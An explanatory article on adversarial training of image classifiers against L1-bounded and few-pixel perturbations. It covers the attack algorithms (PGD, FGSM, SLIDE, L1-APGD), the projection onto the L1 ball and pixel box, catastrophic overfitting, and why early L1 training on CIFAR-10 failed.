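# Adversarial training of image classifiers against L1-bounded and few-pixel (L0) perturbations

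## What does it mean to train a classifier against L1 and L0 perturbations?

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model to resist inputs altered to fool it. An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a label such as "cat" or "truck" to a picture, and the alteration that fools it can be too small for a person to notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large classifier of the time, by shifting the values in a photograph by no more than the smallest step in an 8-bit image encoding. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the difference between it and the original a perturbation. Adversarial training attacks the network throughout its training and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked pictures.

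A defence against altered images needs a limit on what the attacker may change, since an attacker with no limit could replace a cat with a truck. Most of the literature limits the largest change to any single colour value, which permits a faint change everywhere in the image. L1 and L0 limits have proved harder to train against. An L1 limit caps the total size of all the changes, and an L0 limit caps the number of pixels that change, however much each one changes. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) gives physical examples of L0 changes, such as broken pixels in an LED screen or stickers on a road sign. Most experiments on both limits use small images, chiefly from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes.

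### Four measures of one perturbation

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, called features. Each pixel of a colour image has three features, one each for red, green and blue, so a CIFAR-10 image with 1,024 pixels has 3,072 features. If x is the image and δ the perturbation, the classifier receives x + δ.

The threat model is the set of perturbations that the attacker may choose from. It usually requires that the size of the perturbation δ not exceed a budget ε and that every value of the perturbed image x + δ stay between 0 and 1. The second condition, called the box constraint, ensures that the perturbed image has valid pixel values.

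The size of a perturbation δ can be measured in several ways. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any feature. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. L0 is the number of nonzero entries. It is usually called a norm, but it is not a true one, because doubling δ leaves the count unchanged.

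Take a grey image of only four pixels, with values (0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.3), and four ways of changing it:

| Perturbation | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4 |
| (0.04, −0.08, 0.08, 0.16) | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 4 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0.7) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

An L-infinity budget of 0.1 permits only the first perturbation. An L0 budget of one pixel permits the last two but not the first. The first and third perturbations have the same L1 size, so an L1 budget that permits a few large changes also permits small changes with the same total, spread over the whole image.

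### The training objective and the attacks inside it

The usual formal statement of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Write θ for the network's weights, y for the correct label, S for the set of allowed perturbations, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's prediction gets worse. Training then seeks

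min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem: for this image and these weights, which allowed perturbation does the most damage? The outer minimisation is the defender's: which weights keep even that damage small? If the inner maximum is small for an image, then no allowed perturbation of that image can do much harm, whichever attack someone uses to look for one. That guarantee is the attraction of the formulation.

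It holds only for the true maximum, and nobody can compute the true maximum for a large network. Training has to substitute the best perturbation that some particular attack happens to reach. Mądry and colleagues argued that for L-infinity this is good enough. Their attack was projected gradient descent, or PGD, which works as follows:

1. Start from δ = 0, or from a random point of the allowed set.
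2. Compute the loss on x + δ, and its gradient with respect to the input, which gives for each feature the rate at which the loss would rise if that feature rose.
3. Move δ a short distance α in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
4. If δ has left the allowed set, project it, that is, replace it with the nearest allowed perturbation. Then return to step 2.

They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended in many different places but at very similar loss values, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much better maxima. A CIFAR-10 network they trained this way kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. This evidence concerned L-infinity budgets and does not automatically carry over to perturbation sets of a different shape.

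The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, is older and cheaper. It takes one step, of full size, and stops:

δ = ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x).

Goodfellow and colleagues justified the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) with an argument about linear functions. If a network computes roughly a weighted sum of its n features, with weights of average magnitude m, then shifting every feature by ε in the harmful direction changes the sum by εmn. The effect grows with the number of features, even though each changes by only ε, and an image has thousands of features. When they trained a network on a mixture of clean images and FGSM examples of handwritten digits, its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. That result measures resistance only to FGSM, a single-step attack, and multi-step attacks later defeated networks trained on single-step examples.

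Using more attack steps slows training because each one repeats the gradient computation in step 2 of the list above. The computer must run the perturbed image through every layer of the network to get the loss (the forward pass), then work back through all the layers to get the gradient (the backward pass). Each attack step changes δ, so the next one needs a new gradient and can't begin until the previous one has finished. An attack of N steps therefore takes N pairs of forward and backward passes for each batch of images, followed by one more pair to update the weights.

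In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) report that one pass through the CIFAR-10 training images took 25 seconds with a single-step attack and 105 seconds with a seven-step one, roughly the ratio of two forward-backward pairs to eight. Multi-step L1 and L0 training typically uses 10 or 20 steps. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) observe that strong L0 perturbations need more steps than strong perturbations under the other measures. Using a single step therefore saves the most time in L0 training, where it is also least adequate.

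### The steepest step under each norm

In step 3 of PGD, the direction that raises the loss fastest depends on the norm. Over a short distance the loss is nearly linear, so a perturbation δ raises it by about w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …, where w is the gradient. The steepest step is the δ that maximizes this sum within the budget. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) presents the three solutions side by side, at first without the box constraint.

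Under an L-infinity bound, each feature can change by up to ε, regardless of how much the others change. The best perturbation therefore changes every feature by the full ε, upward where the gradient is positive and downward where it is negative. This gives the FGSM formula, δ = ε · sign(w).

An L2 budget limits the length of the whole perturbation δ to ε, so all the features share it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum w·δ is at most ε‖w‖₂, and it reaches that value only when δ points in the same direction as w. The best step is therefore the gradient w rescaled to length ε: δ = ε · w/‖w‖₂.

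Under an L1 constraint, the features also share the budget ε, but a unit of change uses the same amount of it in any feature. Each unit adds at most the largest |wᵢ| to the weighted sum of the changes, so the sum cannot exceed ε times the largest |wᵢ|. A perturbation reaches this bound by using the entire budget on the feature with that weight and leaving the rest of the image unchanged.

Suppose the gradient for the four-pixel image is (1, −2, 2, 4). An L-infinity budget of 0.1 gives the first perturbation in the table, which raises the linear estimate of the loss by 0.9. An L2 budget of 0.2 gives the second, which raises the estimate by 1.0. An L1 budget of 0.4 gives the third, which changes only the last pixel and raises the estimate by 1.6.

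For a linear function, the best L1-bounded perturbation changes only the feature with the largest gradient. In practice, an attack that changes one feature per step needs many steps to build up a perturbation, and Croce and Hein note that it works badly when only a few steps are available. Practical L1 attacks have therefore mostly used coordinate steps, which change the k features with the largest gradients. The box constraint also changes the best perturbation, because L1 budgets in practice are far larger than the range of a single feature.

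L0 has no counterpart to these three steps. An L0 bound limits how many pixels change but not how much each one changes, so without the box constraint an attacker on a linear model could change one pixel by any amount, and the sum would have no maximum. With the box constraint, a maximum exists. For the gradient above, the best single-pixel change raises the fourth pixel from 0.3 to 1, as shown in the last row of the table. However, this change is only the best for the linear estimate, and an attack looking for a better one must search a nonconvex set.

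A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. The perturbations (0.4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0.4) each change one pixel. Their midpoint, (0.2, 0, 0, 0.2), changes two pixels, which exceeds a one-pixel budget. Its L1 size is still 0.4, so all three fit within an L1 budget of 0.4.

An L0 attack has to choose which pixels to change as well as how much to change them. Choosing the pixels is a discrete problem, and the gradient helps with it only indirectly. PGD improves a perturbation in small steps, but under an L0 budget small steps cannot shift the perturbation from one pixel to another. Projection keeps the largest changes and removes the rest, so it discards a small change to a newly promising pixel and keeps the large change already accumulated at an older one. Zhong and Liu report that PGD₀, an earlier attack that simply takes gradient steps and projects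 in this way, is very likely to get stuck in a local maximum.

### The usual budgets on CIFAR-10

Experiments on CIFAR-10 now typically use test budgets of 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2, 12 for L1 and 20 pixels for L0. These numbers measure different things, so comparing them takes a little arithmetic.

The L-infinity budget lets an attacker move all 3,072 features by eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. An L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly, moves every feature by a little over two steps. The L1 budget of 12 can move every feature by about one step, or move twelve features across their whole range, which could turn four black pixels white. The L0 budget of 20 pixels lets an attacker set about 2% of the image's pixels to any colours.

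None of these sets contains another. An L-infinity perturbation that changes every pixel value by the maximum allowed has an L1 size of about 96, eight times the L1 budget. An L1 attacker can turn a black pixel white, which exceeds the L-infinity budget.

An L0 budget can be counted in pixels or in features, which are the individual colour values. Zhong and Liu count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values changes, so a budget of 20 pixels permits changes to as many as 60 features. This factor of three is easy to confuse with the gap between training and test budgets, since attacks made during training may have a larger budget than those used in testing. Zhong and colleagues list 360 for L0 and 24 for L1 among the commonly used values on CIFAR-10, and both are training budgets. The 360 is 120 pixels counted in features, for models tested against 20-pixel attacks. The 24 is twice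 the usual L1 test budget of 12.

### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM takes little compute, which made it an obvious candidate for training, but for years the results were poor. Wong and colleagues traced them to a specific failure, which they named catastrophic overfitting. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on FGSM examples at 8/255, starting each attack from the unperturbed image. The trained network classified 85.18% of clean test images correctly, but its robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under attack, was 0.00% against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

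Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, tracked a network through the same kind of training and found that the collapse was sudden. The network behaved well for a dozen epochs (passes through the training data). Around epoch 13, its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell sharply while its accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, jumped. Someone who measured only accuracy under FGSM would have thought that the defence had improved.

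They define catastrophic overfitting as a sudden rise in a network's accuracy under its training attack, together with a sudden fall to almost zero under a stronger attack within the same threat model. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on training images and worse on new ones, because the FGSM accuracy rises on the test images too. The definition also applies to attacks other than FGSM and norms other than L-infinity, and Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, found L1 training more prone to catastrophic overfitting than L2 or L-infinity training.

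A collapsed network can resist a full-size perturbation and fail against a smaller one. FGSM from a fixed start changes practically every feature by exactly +ε or −ε. Wong and colleagues suggested that the network learns to handle only those values, and they found that the perturbations with which PGD defeats a collapsed network do tend to lie between them. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli mapped the boundary between the network's classes and found that, after the collapse, a new boundary appears along the attack direction. A short FGSM step then crosses into the wrong class, while the full step passes through it and returns to the correct one. The training attack takes only the full step, so it no longer supplies the examples that would correct the fault.

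To remedy this, Wong and colleagues started FGSM from a random point in the allowed set. With a step of 10/255, the random start raised robust accuracy from zero to 46.06%, compared with 50.69% for seven-step PGD training under the same accelerated schedule. But with a step of 16/255, robust accuracy fell back to 0.00% even with the random start.

Later work found that the random start mostly delays the collapse. In the experiments of *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it moved the collapse from about the 20th epoch to about the 70th. At a budget of 16/255, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports 22.24% robust accuracy for FGSM with a random start and 30.65% for ten-step PGD training.

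Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues credited the greater variety of perturbations. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* argues that the random start helps because it makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and the linear estimate behind FGSM is more accurate over shorter distances.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers a third explanation, that the random start matters because it lets a network recover once a collapse has begun. The supporting experiment removed the random start and ran PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse occurred. That network collapsed several times and recovered each time, while ordinary random-start training failed after about 15,000 batches. The experiment shows that a random start is not necessary, though it does not rule out that shorter perturbations also help. A year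 later, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli still considered the cause of the collapse unclear.

### The attacks that measure robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is always measured against a specific attack at a specific budget. It is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy at that budget, because a better attack can only lower it. The bound can be far above the true value. Croce and Hein tested one CIFAR-10 defence that kept 75.0% accuracy at an L1 budget of 12 under the gradient-based attack ALMA, but only 16.9% under a combination of attacks. The defence obscured its gradients, which made ALMA less effective but did not affect an attack that doesn't use gradients.

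For this reason, researchers report results under fixed ensembles of attacks and count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Croce and Hein's L1-AutoAttack contains an adaptive form of PGD with two different loss functions; FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label; and Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's outputs. Zhong and Liu's Sparse-AutoAttack (sAA) covers L0 budgets with the random search Sparse-RS and two versions of their own gradient attack, Sparse-PGD, which differ in how they compute the gradient. Each of these three attacks runs for 10,000 iterations.

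## How does the limit on pixel values change an L1 attack?

The box constraint, which requires every pixel value to be valid, excludes a large part of the L1 ball, the set of points within L1 distance ε of the original image x. An attack can only use points that are in both the ball and the box. Croce and Hein argue that earlier gradient attacks on L1 budgets handled the box only approximately, which made them weaker than necessary.

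The box matters less under the other norms. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 limits each feature separately, and so does the box, so each feature still has a single allowed interval, though it may be shorter. A feature at 0.99 can rise by 0.01 instead of 0.031, and clipping (moving any value below 0 up to 0 and any value above 1 down to 1) handles this exactly. Features share an L2 budget of 0.5, but even a perturbation that puts all of it on one feature often fits inside the box. The usual L1 budget is 12, so the corners of the L1 ball are 12 units from x, but a feature can move by at most 1 before it leaves the box. If an attack ignores the box and puts its whole budget on one feature, clipping removes at least eleven twelfths of the step.

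### Projecting onto the ball and the box at once

Each iteration of PGD moves the perturbed image to a new point u, which may violate the budget, the box or both. The projection then has to find the nearest allowed point. For each feature i, write

- aᵢ = |uᵢ − xᵢ| for the size of the proposed change;
- rᵢ for the room in that direction, which is 1 − xᵢ if the proposal raises the feature and xᵢ if it lowers it;
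- cᵢ for the size of the change that remains after projection.

The nearest allowed point never changes a feature in the direction opposite to u, so only the sizes cᵢ of the changes are unknown. These sizes minimize ½ Σ (aᵢ − cᵢ)² subject to 0 ≤ cᵢ ≤ rᵢ and Σ cᵢ ≤ ε.

If cutting every change back to the available room already brings the total to ε or less, nothing more is needed. Otherwise the changes have to shrink further. The usual method for such problems, a Lagrange multiplier, puts a price λ on each unit of budget, so that feature i contributes ½(aᵢ − cᵢ)² + λcᵢ. This is smallest at cᵢ = aᵢ − λ, or at the nearer end of the interval from 0 to rᵢ if aᵢ − λ falls outside it:

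cᵢ = max{0, min{aᵢ − λ, rᵢ}}.

All features have the same λ, and the correct value is the one that uses up the budget exactly:

Σ max{0, min{aᵢ − λ, rᵢ}} = ε.

Croce and Hein solve this threshold equation by sorting. As λ rises from zero, the change cᵢ stays at rᵢ until λ reaches aᵢ − rᵢ, then shrinks at the same rate as λ grows, and reaches zero at λ = aᵢ. (If aᵢ is smaller than rᵢ, it shrinks from the start.) The total is therefore a chain of straight segments that can bend only at these 2d values, where d is the number of features. The algorithm works as follows:

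1. Compute aᵢ − rᵢ and aᵢ for every feature, and sort all 2d values.
2. Start at λ = 0. Record the total of the changes and count the features whose changes are shrinking.
3. Go to the next value in the sorted list. Lower the total by the distance moved times the count. Add one to the count if a feature has just started to shrink, and subtract one if a feature has just reached zero.
4. When the total drops below ε, return to the start of that segment. The solution is λ = λ_start + (total − ε)/count, with the total and count as they stood there.

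Sorting the list takes on the order of d log d operations, and walking along it takes on the order of d. For a CIFAR-10 image, the list has 6,144 entries. The standard projection onto the L1 ball alone also takes O(d log d), so handling the box constraint exactly adds almost no computation.

Das Gupta, Kumar and Xiao (2010), in *L1 Projections with Box Constraints*, solved the same projection problem eleven years before Croce and Hein, for applications such as estimating a sparse set of coefficients whose bounds are known. Their solution has the same three cases: a coordinate is zero, sits at its bound, or equals the proposed value minus a common threshold. Their algorithm is faster in the worst case than Croce and Hein's. It avoids the full sort by testing the median of the remaining bend points and narrowing the search to one side of it, which takes time proportional to d. They credit Nimrod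 Megiddo and Arie Tamir, who published a linear-time method for a broader class of quadratic problems in 1993. Croce and Hein mention a different predecessor, a 2019 paper by Wang and colleagues that gives the form of the solution without an algorithm. They say they learned of it only after their own paper had been accepted. Croce and Hein's contribution was therefore mainly a practical L1 attack built on the projection, with measurements of what it gains, rather than the projection itself.

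### Projecting first and clipping afterwards

Croce and Hein compared their method with two earlier L1 attacks, one from Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, and one from Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. Both use a shortcut: they project u onto the L1 ball as if the box did not exist, then clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. In the notation above, the shortcut finds a threshold λ₁ from

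Σ max{0, aᵢ − λ₁} = ε

and applies the limits rᵢ only afterwards. The threshold therefore accounts for changes that clipping is about to remove.

An image with two features illustrates the effect. Let x = (0.9, 0.5), let the proposed point be u = (1.9, 0.9), and let ε = 0.4. The proposed changes are 1.0 and 0.4, but the first feature can increase by only 0.1 before it reaches the maximum of 1.

| | Change to feature 1 | Change to feature 2 | Budget used | Resulting point |
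|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed step | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | (1.9, 0.9) |
| Shortcut, after ball projection (λ₁ = 0.6) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | (1.3, 0.5) |
| Shortcut, after clipping | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | (1.0, 0.5) |
| Exact projection (λ = 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | (1.0, 0.8) |

The ball projection assigns the entire budget of 0.4 to the first feature and cancels the change to the second. The first feature can change by only 0.1 before it reaches the pixel limit, so clipping leaves a perturbation of size 0.1. The exact projection assigns 0.1 to the first feature and the remaining 0.3 to the second.

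Croce and Hein prove that, for any proposed point u, the shortcut never ends farther from x in L1 distance than the exact projection. The threshold λ₁ brings the total change down to ε before clipping, so after clipping the total is ε or less. The exact projection therefore needs a threshold no larger than λ₁, and a smaller threshold leaves every change at least as large. The shortcut ends strictly closer to x if the ball projection produces an invalid pixel value and the exact projection uses the whole budget. Clipping only moves a feature back toward its original value, so the shortcut always returns an allowed perturbation, but it makes some allowed perturbations hard to reach.

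The shortcut leaves more of the budget unused when the attack changes few features in one step. Croce and Hein simulated attack steps on random images and applied both the shortcut and the exact projection to each result. When a step changed fewer than about 50 features, the shortcut left the image deep inside the L1 ball, while the exact projection kept it on the surface. A perturbation can be strong without using the full budget, but wherever the loss is nearly linear, the most damaging perturbations use all of it. An attack that keeps falling back into the interior then has to use its iterations to return to the surface.

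### The steepest step inside the box

The box also changes the direction in which an attack should move. Without it, the steepest L1 step changes only the feature with the largest gradient. With it, the problem becomes

maximize Σ wᵢδᵢ subject to Σ |δᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i,

where w is again the gradient. One unit of change to feature i adds |wᵢ| to the sum as long as the feature has room. Transferring some of the change from a feature with a larger gradient to one with a smaller gradient can only lower the sum. The best perturbation therefore takes the features in order of gradient size, pushes each one all the way to 0 or 1, and stops when the budget runs out. The last feature gets whatever remains.

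The earlier four-pixel example had image (0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.3) and gradient (1, −2, 2, 4). With the earlier budget of 0.4, the box makes no difference, because the last pixel can rise by up to 0.7. With a budget of 1.7, the last pixel rises to 1, which uses 0.7. The second pixel then falls to 0 and the third rises to 1, which uses another 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 goes to the first pixel. The perturbation (0.1, −0.5, 0.4, 0.7) changes all four pixels and raises the linear estimate of the loss by 4.7. Without the box, the attack would have raised the estimate by 6.8 by changing only the last pixel, but that pixel would then have a value of 2, which is not valid in an image.

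Croce and Hein calculated how many features this step changes on average if the pixel values are independent and uniformly random between 0 and 1. The room in each feature, z, is then also uniformly random, whatever the sign of the gradient. The step reaches an m-th feature only if the first m − 1 features together have too little room for the budget, so the expected number is

E[k] = Σ P(z₁ + … + zₘ₋₁ ≤ ε), summed over m from 1 to d.

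For ε = 12 this comes to about 24.67. A rough calculation gives the same answer. Each feature has half a unit of room on average. The last feature usually has more room than the step uses, by about a third of a unit on average, so the changed features have about 12⅓ units of room in total. Dividing this by ½ gives 24⅔ features.

The estimate doesn't depend much on whether the image is random noise or a real photograph. A feature with value v can increase by up to 1 − v or decrease by up to v. If its gradient is equally likely to point either way, the feature can move an average of one half in that direction, whatever its value. Croce and Hein therefore treat 2ε as a reasonable guide to the number of features to change, though the best number for a particular image depends on its pixel values and gradient. At ε = 12, the steepest step changes many more than one feature, but less than 1% of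 the features in a CIFAR-10 image.

### SLIDE changes a fixed number of features

Attacks had moved away from one-feature steps before anyone worked this out. Tramèr and Boneh wanted an L1 attack that was cheap enough to run throughout training, and found PGD with the steepest L1 step far too slow. They replaced it with Sparse ℓ1 Descent, or SLIDE. Each iteration does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation.
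2. Ignore any feature that is already at 0 or 1 and whose gradient points out of the box.
3. Select the features whose gradients are in the top fraction by size, for example the top 1%. Call their number k.
4. Move each selected feature by η/k in the direction of its gradient's sign, where η is the step size. The whole step then has an L1 size of η.
5. Project back onto the allowed set, using the shortcut.

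In Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 experiments, SLIDE used a step size of 3.06 and the top 1% of features, so every step changed 31 features by about 0.1 each.

Tramèr and Boneh compared SLIDE with one-feature PGD and with an attack based on the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, another constrained optimization method, on undefended classifiers of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images. In runs of up to 1,000 steps, SLIDE reached a much higher loss than either if the fraction of selected features was well chosen. They attribute Frank–Wolfe's poor result to its step size, which shrinks in proportion to one over the iteration number and so gives the first few steps too much influence. SLIDE also came close to EAD, a slower attack that searches for perturbations with a small L1 norm. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against L1 attacks, each attack left 66.6% of images correctly classified at a budget of 2000/255,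 about 7.8.

Maini and colleagues use a similar attack, but draw k at random between 5 and 20 at every step. Their attack also skips changes that would push a feature outside its allowed range. They point out that without this rule, an attack that changes one feature at a time can get stuck choosing a feature already at its limit, with clipping undoing the change each time.

The steepest step inside the box partly justifies these choices in hindsight, since the 31 features that SLIDE changes are not far from the expected 25. But SLIDE changes the same number of features for every image and iteration, and the shortcut projection wastes the most budget when a step is very sparse.

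### L1-APGD adjusts the number of features

Croce and Hein's attack, L1-APGD, uses the same kind of coordinate step as SLIDE, followed by the exact projection. It adjusts the number of features changed per step and the step size during the run, so the user sets only the number of iterations, N. Changing only 2ε features per step would make slow progress in 10 or 100 iterations, so L1-APGD starts by changing many features at once and changes fewer later.

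1. **Start.** Set the number of features per update to one fifth of d, and the step size to η = ε. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 12, the first update changes 614 features by about 0.02 each, or five steps of an 8-bit colour scale.
2. **Step.** Compute the gradient, move the selected features by equal amounts in the directions of their gradients' signs, and project exactly onto the ball and the box.
3. **Remember.** If the new perturbation has a higher loss than any earlier one, store it as the best so far.
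4. **Update the number of features.** Every 0.04N iterations, rounded up, count the features that the best perturbation changes, and set the number for the next updates to two thirds of that count. An attack of 100 iterations does this every four iterations.
5. **Update the step size.** At the same checkpoints, compare the new number of features with the previous one. If it is at least 95% of the previous number, divide η by 1.5, but never go below ε/10. If it has fallen by more than that, set η back to ε.
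6. **Restart.** Whenever η is at its full value after a checkpoint, continue from the best perturbation found so far instead of the current one.

The attack adjusts its step size according to whether the number of features changed by the best perturbation is still falling. If it is, sparser updates may lead to parts of the allowed set that earlier updates could not easily reach, and a large step is useful for exploring them. If the number has levelled off, the perturbation is probably close to its final form and large steps overshoot. At ε = 12, the step size can fall from 12 through 8, 5.3 and so on to a minimum of 1.2. The algorithm does not force the updates toward the theoretical number of features, yet Croce and Hein observed that by the final iterations the updates changed on the order of 2ε features on average, with some variation between networks.

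A second version of the attack starts with a larger budget than the final one, ε. The most damaging perturbations tend to lie on low-dimensional faces of the allowed set, where most features are unchanged or at a pixel limit, and it can take many iterations to reach them from inside the set. These points lie well inside a larger L1 ball, so the attack spends the first 30% of its iterations with a budget of 3ε, the next 30% with 2ε, and the last 40% with ε (36, 24 and 12 for a test budget of 12), always staying within the pixel limits. Between phases, it projects the result onto the smaller set and continues from there. Only perturbations from the last phase count as results, since earlier ones may exceed ε.

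### How much stronger the attacks became

Croce and Hein tested SLIDE and the larger-radii version of L1-APGD on twelve CIFAR-10 networks, with 1,000 test images, 100 iterations and ε = 12. Robust accuracy was lower under L1-APGD than under SLIDE on eleven of the networks, by 1.4 to 11.7 percentage points. The table shows five of the twelve. For SLIDE, it includes the lowest result from five values of k (0.1% to 10% of the features) and the combined result over ten random restarts.

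| How the network was trained | No attack | SLIDE, k = 1% | SLIDE, best of five k | SLIDE, ten restarts | L1-APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against L1-APGD | 87.1% | 66.6% | 64.4% | 65.9% | 61.3% |
| Against L1, L2 and L-infinity together (Maini and colleagues) | 82.1% | 53.2% | 51.7% | 51.7% | 49.7% |
| Against L2 attacks | 89.1% | 32.3% | 32.3% | 28.1% | 27.1% |
| Against L-infinity attacks | 88.7% | 14.2% | 14.2% | 8.7% | 8.0% |
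| With a defence that obscures gradients | 79.4% | 33.3% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 41.4% |

On the eleven networks where L1-APGD did better, one run of it was stronger than even ten restarts of SLIDE. L1-APGD was also only slightly slower. On a ResNet-18, a small standard network, 100 iterations on 1,000 images took about 27 seconds for L1-APGD and 25 for SLIDE. L1-APGD did not do better on the network in the last row, whose obscured gradients also hindered ALMA. Square Attack lowered that network's accuracy to 20.2%.

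Some of SLIDE's disadvantage comes from its fixed k. Of the five values tested, the default of 1% was best on eight networks, 3% on three, and 0.1% on one. A poor choice can make the attack much weaker. The L-infinity-trained network in the table kept 14.2% accuracy against SLIDE with k at 1%, and 59.4% with k at 10%. Testing with a poor k overstates a network's robustness, and training with a fixed k can do more harm. But L1-APGD also beat the best of the five values on the same eleven networks, so tuning k removes only part of SLIDE's disadvantage.

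To isolate the effect of the projection, Croce and Hein ran SLIDE, the attack of Maini and colleagues and both versions of L1-APGD with the exact projection and again with the shortcut. They used 100 iterations on two networks, one trained against L1 attacks and one against L2 attacks. The exact projection gave a higher loss and lower robust accuracy in almost every case. The improvement was slight for the two older attacks and larger for L1-APGD, especially on the L2-trained network. They report these comparisons only as curves, so it is not possible to calculate exactly how much the projection, the changing number of features, the changing step size and the larger initial budgets each contributed to the differences in the table. The curves do suggest that replacing the shortcut in SLIDE would not have been enough to match L1-APGD. On the same two networks, L1-APGD without the larger initial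 budgets was stronger after 25 iterations than the older attacks were after 100.

L1-APGD also outperforms SLIDE on other datasets. On CIFAR-100 at ε = 12, SLIDE left an L2-trained network with 17.7% accuracy, and L1-APGD left it with 14.6%. On ImageNet, where the images are much larger, Croce and Hein used ε = 60. L1-APGD lowered the accuracy of an L-infinity-trained network to 6.3%, against 11.5% for SLIDE, but the gap was only about one point on an L2-trained network, at 43.6% for L1-APGD and 44.7% for SLIDE. SLIDE needed a new setting of k = 0.1% of the features for these images. For the usual input of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 150 features, fairly close to the 120 that the 2ε guide suggests.

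The limit on pixel values also matters for attacks that use no gradients. The original Square Attack, written for L-infinity and L2 budgets, proposes random square-shaped changes on the surface of the ball and clips them to the valid pixel range. Croce and Hein found that this worked poorly for L1. Their version enlarges each proposed change by a factor of three and then projects it onto the intersection of the L1 ball and the valid range, which produces sparser perturbations and a stronger attack.

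## Why did multi-step L1 training fail at first, and what made it work?

During adversarial training, a network learns only from the perturbations that the attack finds. In 2019 and 2020, three research groups trained CIFAR-10 networks against L1 attacks alone. Two of the groups produced networks that resisted the training attack but little else. All three used multi-step attacks, the usual protection against catastrophic overfitting.

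### Networks that resisted only their training attack

Maini and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 for 50 epochs at an L1 budget of 12. Their training attack took 50 steps and changed 5 to 20 features per step. The trained network had 73.3% accuracy on clean images and 69.1% against a 100-step version of the training attack with ten random restarts. Its accuracy was only 8.4% against the Pointwise Attack, a gradient-free method that starts from a noisy, misclassified copy of the image and restores the original values one by one for as long as the label stays wrong. Against all the L1 attacks combined, accuracy was 7.9%. These tests used 1,000 images.

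Even salt-and-pepper noise, which sets randomly chosen values to 0 or 1, was more effective than the gradient attack, lowering the accuracy to 35.5%. On the five other networks in the same comparison, the gradient attack was stronger than both the noise and the Pointwise Attack. L1 training had apparently made the gradient attack ineffective without making the network robust.

*Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result for a ResNet-20 at the same budget. The L1-trained network classified 84.3% of clean images correctly, but only 22.3% under the more damaging of two L1 attacks. The attacks were PGD and the Brendel–Bethge attack, which follows the boundary between classes to look for the smallest successful perturbation. Croce and Hein note that the Brendel–Bethge attack more than halved the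 accuracy measured with PGD, so accuracy under PGD alone must have been above 44%.

In both studies, L2 training protected against L1 attacks better than L1 training did. Under L1 attacks, the L2-trained networks had an accuracy of 46.6% in Maini and colleagues' study and 34.2% in Liu and colleagues' study. L1 training was more successful on handwritten digits, where Maini and colleagues used much the same L1 attack and trained a network that reached 70.0% accuracy at an L1 budget of 10.

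These numbers were measured after training, so they don't show whether the robustness disappeared suddenly or never developed. They are consistent with a known weakness of adversarial training. The training loss falls when the network classifies damaging perturbations correctly, but also when the attack stops finding them.

Tramèr and Boneh explained how a network can cause a gradient attack to fail in this way. Most pixels in their images of handwritten digits were black, and an L-infinity-trained network had learned to respond strongly to a pixel only once its value passed about 0.3. The strong response therefore had no gradient at a black pixel, so the gradient did not show an attack with an L1 or L2 budget which pixels to brighten. Under PGD with an L2 budget, the L-infinity-trained network kept 78.1% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a network trained against that attack. The Boundary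 Attack, which uses no gradients, cut the L-infinity-trained network's accuracy to 14.0%. The L2-trained network could have lowered its training loss through the same mechanism, and it is partly luck that it did not. The failed CIFAR-10 networks may not have used this mechanism, but their results follow the same pattern.

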